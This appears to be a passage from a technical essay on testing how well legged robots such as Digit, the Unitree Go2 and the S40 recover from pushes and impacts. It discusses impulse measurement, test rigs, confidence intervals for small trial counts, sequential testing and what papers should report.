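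A swung weight released from a height *h* above its lowest point reaches that point at a speed of $\sqrt{2gh}$, so no gauge is needed to measure its speed. A 2 kg weight released from half a meter arrives at 3.1 m/s, with a momentum of 6.3 kg·m/s.

Payloads are the easiest disturbance to repeat, since they can be fully described with a scale and a ruler. But the robot carries the payload from the start, so the test measures how well it copes with a constant load, not how well it recovers from an unexpected disturbance. Fans are much harder to control. The airspeed varies across the jet, so a reading taken at the fan is a poor guide to the wind at the drone. The force also grows with the square of the speed, so a speed 10 percent too high produces a force 21 percent too high.

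Disturbances injected through software, such as Shi and colleagues' false orientation readings, can be repeated exactly, but they leave out physical contact.

### Peak force and impulse

Papers usually describe a push by its peak force, the highest reading on the gauge. The impulse adds up the force over the whole push:

$$F_{\text{peak}} = \max_t \lVert F(t) \rVert, \qquad J = \int F(t)\, dt$$

Impulse, measured in newton-seconds (kg·m/s), equals the change in momentum that the push would cause if nothing else acted on the robot. Pushes with the same peak force can have very different impulses. The last column below lists the speed each pull would give a freely sliding 15 kg body.

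| Pull | Peak | Duration | Impulse | Speed gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick jerk, rising and falling evenly | 50 N | 0.2 s | 5 N·s | 0.3 m/s |
| Slow tug of the same shape | 50 N | 1 s | 25 N·s | 1.7 m/s |
| Steady pull | 50 N | 1 s | 50 N·s | 3.3 m/s |

A robot's feet resist the pull, so it won't reach these speeds, but the steady pull still demands ten times as much of them as the jerk does. All three count as 50 N pulls, and all fall within a 50 N training bound because the adversary may apply its maximum force for any length of time. A team that tests only with jerks is therefore testing only the easier disturbances that the bound permits.

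Impulse alone isn't enough either. A 5 N pull held for ten seconds also delivers 50 N·s, but a walking robot can lean against it. The height of the push matters too, because a higher push tips the robot more. Unlike any single number, the force curve together with the point and direction of the pull contains all of this information.

### A pneumatic ram

Weng and colleagues borrowed their rig from research on car crashes and sports helmets. Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line, and the operator sets its speed by adjusting the air pressure. Between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, the speed varied linearly with pressure to within 0.1 m/s.

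The test robot was Digit, a humanoid, walking in place. The ram struck it from the front, 99 cm above the floor, through blocks of foam. For each controller, the team raised the pressure step by step and stopped after two falls in a row. They tested three controllers: one built on a simplified model of walking (13 impacts), one that combined a learned planner with a conventional low-level controller (9 impacts), and an older version of the manufacturer's own (14 impacts).

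They argue that a fair test should specify the ram's momentum instead of its force, because the force depends partly on the robot. At high speeds, the ram slowed down faster against the manufacturer's controller than against the model-based one, so the same hit produced different forces. This is a good argument, but the ram sometimes bounced, so its initial momentum doesn't fully determine the impulse on the robot. The robot receives all of the ram's momentum if the ram stops dead, and another 3.2 N·s if it bounces back at 0.5 m/s, leaving aside any push from the compressed air during contact.

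A harder hit did not always produce a worse result. With the learned planner, Digit recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216. With the manufacturer's controller, it fell at 3.89 and 4.26 m/s but recovered at 4.23. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the complex feedback in the robot's walking control but don't investigate further. The result probably also depends on when in the stride the ram hits, which they did not fix because they thought forcing a particular phase would be unfair. So although a rig removes the variation in the push, much of the variation in the outcome remains, and the number of trials needed may not fall by much.

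The ranking of the controllers has the same problem. The paper names the model-based controller as the best, with a survived impact of 26.4 kg·m/s, but the manufacturer's controller survived an impact at 4.23 m/s, which works out to 27.1 kg·m/s. "Best" must therefore refer to the overall record, which is limited evidence with 9 to 14 impacts at differing speeds. The authors call the study preliminary.

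Digit also hung loosely from an overhead rail, so it could not hit the floor. The team identified falls from an operator's judgment and the motion data. The rail is sensible protection for an expensive robot, but a log of body contact on such a rig would show no violations even if the robot fell every time. The team should replace the contact constraint with a substitute, such as a limit on tilt or torso height, and set it before testing.

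### A draft standard

No finished standard for disturbance rejection tests of legged robots seems to exist. The standards organization ASTM opened a work item, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots*, in June 2023, with Bowen Weng as technical contact. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists it as the group's only proposal and shows no active standards.

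The draft was still a work item in August 2026, when *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) analyzed a test conducted under it. In the test, a pendulum struck a Unitree Go2 running the manufacturer's software, and the experimenters measured how far the robot's position and heading had shifted once it was stable again.

The 2023 study had criticized pendulums because gravity limits their speed, but the limit isn't very tight for robots of this size. A 6.4 kg weight released from 87 cm would match the 26.4 kg·m/s impact on Digit, though reaching the pneumatic ram's top speed of about 10 m/s would take a drop of five meters. A pendulum is also much cheaper than the ram.

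### What ten trials can show

Suppose a robot stays up in *k* of *n* independent runs. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

and *X* is the number of successes in *n* runs. In other words, the interval leaves out success rates that would make a result this high, or this low, very unlikely.

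| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0/10 | 0–31% |
| 4/10 | 12–74% |
| 7/10 | 35–93% |
| 8/10 | 44–97% |
| 10/10 | 69–100% |
| 90/100 | 82–95% |

Ten runs are too few to tell whether a robot that stayed up in seven of them falls most of the time or rarely.

Fisher's exact test compares two policies by holding the total number of successes fixed and calculating how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as observed. On the S40, the gameplay filter and the critic-based filter had 11 fall-free runs out of 20 between them, split 7 to 4. If the filters were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 37 percent of the time. The table shows the test results for this and other published counts.

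| Comparison on hardware | Successes | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| S40 under pulls: gameplay filter, critic-based filter | 7/10, 4/10 | 0.37 |
| S40 under pulls: gameplay filter, task policy alone | 7/10, 0/10 | 0.003 |
| S40 on irregular ground: gameplay filter, critic-based filter | 10/10, 5/10 | 0.03 |
| Go2 under pulls: gameplay filter, maker's controller | 8/10, 7/10 | 1.0 |
| Go1 on an oiled floor: newer collision filter, older one | 9/10, 2/10 | 0.005 |
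| G1 on five terrains: adversarial training, random errors | 90/100, 64/100 | < 0.0001 |

Ten runs are enough to tell a policy that works from one that doesn't, but not to separate two decent policies. If the true success rates were 70 and 40 percent, a team would need between 40 and 50 runs per policy for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A high *p* isn't evidence that two policies perform equally well either. On the Go2, the filter's true success rate could be about 25 points lower than that of the manufacturer's controller or more than 40 points higher. For the same reason, finding no significant difference between simulation and hardware results doesn't show that a policy does as well on the robot as in simulation.

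For a safety constraint, the interesting quantity is a small failure rate, and it takes many trials to establish one. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that *q* is below 1 percent, the team needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

so 299 runs without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to 473. Ten clean runs only show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 26 percent.

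Completing 299 safe runs would be demanding but feasible. The S40's safe runs with the gameplay filter took 26 seconds on average, so 299 of them would take a little over two hours of walking, or about 27 hours with five minutes of preparation each. Wear on the robot and the patience of the person handling the rope are probably bigger obstacles than time.

NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) sets a more modest goal for emergency robots, 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. A robot meets it by completing 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one or 30 with three. The rule is slightly stricter than necessary, since eight repetitions without a fault would be enough. By this rule, the S40's ten clean runs on irregular ground pass, but its seven successes in ten runs under pulls don't.

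All these figures describe the average over the pulls the experimenter happened to make, so even 299 clean runs would not establish a claim about every permitted pull. They also describe only one trained network. Reinforcement learning produces different networks from different random seeds, so a hundred runs of one network are weak evidence of how reliably the training method produces a good one. Measuring that reliability requires training several networks and testing them all.

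### Pulls in the same run

Counting pulls instead of runs makes the sample look larger without adding any data. On the S40, the gameplay filter's 10 runs become 56 pulls, and the comparison with the critic-based filter becomes 53 of 56 against 22 of 28. Fisher's test then gives a *p* of about 0.05 instead of 0.37.

The pull counts have a peculiar structure:

| Controller on the S40 | Runs with a fall | Pulls not withstood | Pulls per run |
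|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 3 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Critic-based filter | 6 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Task policy alone | 10 | 10 | 1.6 |

The first two columns agree because a fall ends the run, so each run can include at most one failed pull. A robot that stays upright keeps adding successful pulls until it reaches the goal. The number of pulls therefore depends on how the robot performs, whereas Fisher's test assumes that the experimenter chose it beforehand.

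If every pull had the same independent chance of toppling the robot, falls divided by pulls would be a reasonable estimate of that chance, even though each run stops at a fall. But pulls in the same run aren't independent. They share the battery charge, the patch of floor and the mood of the person pulling, who sees how the robot coped with the last pull and adjusts the next. A standard correction is to divide the number of pulls by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of pulls per run and ρ is the correlation between them. With a ρ of 0.3, which is only a guess, the 56 pulls would count as about 24 independent ones.

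The definition of a pull adds some uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues merged tugs less than a second apart, so a single withstood pull may be one tug or several.

Counting runs also has a weakness, because the result depends on how many pulls each run contains. At a rate of three falls in 56 pulls, a robot would survive about 90 percent of runs with two pulls but only 58 percent of runs with ten. Controllers being compared should therefore face the same schedule of pulls. The simplest design is one pull per run, at a time and strength that the team draws at random in advance. If runs must contain several pulls, the analysis should treat the whole run as the unit, for example by resampling complete runs to calculate a confidence interval.

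### Passing one measure and failing another

Suppose three policies each control a walking robot for ten runs of 1,000 time steps. The constraint is that only the feet may touch the ground, and the budget allows violations in an average of 10 time steps per run. The commanded speed is 0.5 m/s.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Walks cleanly, falls once near the end | Scrapes a shin now and then | Crouches and stays put |
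| Fall-free runs | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Largest force withstood | 90 N | 70 N | 150 N |
| Average cost (budget 10) | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Runs with any violation | 1/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Speed error | 0.06 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

Policy A spends 80 steps on the ground in its one bad run, an average of 8 per run, so it meets the budget despite the fall. Policy B never falls and tracks its command best, but it breaks the budget. Policy C has an excellent safety record but is useless. B would look best if a paper reported only the speed error, and C would look best if it reported only the average cost.

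These mismatches occur in practice. For example, the S40's handwritten gait did fairly well in the maximum-force test but fell in all ten walking runs.

Violation frequency needs a careful definition because it can mean either the share of steps that violate a constraint or the share of runs with any violation. When the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the share of violating steps equals the average total cost per run divided by the run length, so reporting it alongside the average cost adds no information. The share of runs with any violation is worth reporting because it distinguishes one long violation in a single run from short violations across many runs. When the constraint is to stay out of a failure set, only the share of runs matters.

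An average cost also needs an interval, and here ten trials are even less informative than they are for falls. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard methods that Chen and Weng review, bounds the error of an average over *n* independent runs when each run's value lies between 0 and 1:

$$\lvert \hat\mu - \mu \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} \quad \text{with 95 percent confidence}$$

For ten runs, the margin is 0.43, so a team that measures violations in 0.5 percent of steps can't use this formula to conclude much about whether the policy meets a 1 percent budget. Methods that account for the small spread between runs do better, but they can't rule out a rare, severe failure that the ten trials missed.

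### Stopping early without cheating

Doing ten more runs because the first ten were inconclusive raises the false positive rate of an ordinary significance test. If a team tested a fresh set of runs up to five times and stopped at the first *p* below 0.05, two equally good policies would appear different 23 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). Adding new runs to the old ones makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

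Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, propose a test called STEP that lets experimenters check the results after every trial. The experimenters first set a maximum number of trials and a permitted rate of false positives. A program then calculates, for each possible number of trials, which pairs of success counts are far enough apart to justify stopping. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the whole sequence of trials.

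In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of 50 trials each. STEP and two older sequential tests would have reached a decision after 17 to 23 trials per version. When the success rates were 68 and 76 percent, on a task with a carrot and a plate, none of the tests reached a decision after 100 trials each. A lead of one run in ten may therefore be too small to rank two controllers, even after 100 trials of each.

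STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1, which would include the share of time steps that satisfy a constraint. Their test keeps a running score *X* that starts at 1:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big(1 + \xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big)$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the results of the new and the old policy in trial *n*, and ξ, between 0 and 1, is a stake that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, *X* doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The team can therefore stop as soon as *X* reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with a false-positive rate no higher than that. With a constant stake of 0.5, eight trials in a row in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails would be enough, since $1.5^8$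 is about 26.

On existing robot-arm data, a test using finer scores needed up to 50 percent fewer trials than sequential tests on success alone. Logging the constraint at every step may therefore save hardware time as well as describing safety better. But the test still compares averages, so it could rate policy A, described above, as better than policy B.

Comparing many policies also raises the risk of a false positive. Five policies form ten pairs, and if each pair has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, at least one is quite likely. The usual correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of pairs, which gives 0.017 for the three controllers on the S40. The gameplay filter's lead over the task policy under pulls is still significant at that threshold, but its lead over the critic-based filter on irregular ground (p = 0.03) is not.

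*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) wastes less of the permitted error by passing a pair's share on to the undecided pairs once that pair is decided. It also runs more trials on policies that are hard to tell apart. Simulation results can set how the error is divided at the start, but a poor simulator only slows the procedure and doesn't make the ranking less reliable. The method used up to 50 percent fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods.

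### Adding simulated trials

Simulated runs are cheap, so several groups have tried to use them to narrow the interval around a hardware result. *SureSim*, the method of Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pairs each real trial with a simulated copy that has the same objects and starting positions. In its simpler, two-stage form, the estimate of real performance is

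$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f_i\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $Y_i$ is the result of a real trial, $f_i$ is the result of its simulated copy and the second sum covers *N* additional simulated trials. Suppose a robot stays up in 14 of 20 real runs, while the simulator predicts 17 for the same runs. The correction is −15 points. If the robot stays up in 88 percent of 1,000 further simulated runs, the estimate is 73 percent.

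The 20 pairs limit how precise the correction can be. The interval shrinks when the simulator is wrong in a consistent way, but simulation may not help at all if it fails to predict which runs go wrong. The paper includes one such case. In its successful robot-arm experiments, the method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer hardware trials.

Pull tests are hard to pair with simulated trials. A team could replay the recorded force on a simulated robot, but that force depended partly on how the real robot moved. A ram or pendulum with a known mass and speed would be much easier to reproduce in simulation, which is another reason to prefer one.

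Chen and Weng avoid pairing. Before each real trial, their algorithm bets against every candidate value of the true average, and it drops a candidate once the winnings against it reach 20 times the initial stake. The algorithm uses a bank of simulators to choose its bets but settles them using only real results, so bad simulators widen the interval of remaining candidates without making it invalid. The Go2 impact test had no matching simulator, so the algorithm used a bank of invented distributions.

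Averaged over their tasks, the intervals were about 32 percent narrower than those of the rigorous baselines with up to 30 trials, but only 10 percent narrower with up to 10, so simulation helps least in studies with few trials, which need it most. These methods also assume that the real trials are independent draws from one fixed set of conditions. That assumption fails if the person pulling on the robot pulls harder as the afternoon goes on.

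### What a paper should report

A reader who wants to judge whether a constraint held outside training needs at least the following.

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Training bound | Largest disturbance in training, where it could act and how fast it could change |
| Measured disturbance | Force curve, or the mass and speed of the striking object, with point and direction, for every run |
| Constraint log | Definition, budget and cost of each constraint, run by run, and how the log treats the time after a fall |
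| Matched baselines | The same training with random disturbances under the same bound and budget, on the same robot |
| Trial count | Planned number, stopping rule, discarded runs, pulls per run and number of separately trained policies |
| Tuning on the robot | Every setting tried on hardware, and which runs informed the choice |

Nguyen and colleagues already supply the bound, the force curves and the counts for the S40. Most of the remaining items take little extra work because the robot already records its joint angles. Matched baselines take the most, since they double the hardware time. The team should also switch between policies in random order, because motors heat up and experimenters get better at pulling. Ideally, the person pulling the rope should not know which policy is running.

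Tuning on the robot can inflate a policy's reported safety, and it deserves more attention than it gets. SPiDR's penalty weight was chosen this way, and As and colleagues are unusually open about it. Suppose a team tries five settings that are all equally good, with a true safe rate of 70 percent, and gives each one ten runs. The chance that at least one setting has nine or ten safe runs is 55 percent. If the team reports the best setting using those same ten runs, it will probably overstate the policy's safety by 20 percentage points or more. Freezing the chosen setting and then running a fresh set of trials avoids this bias.
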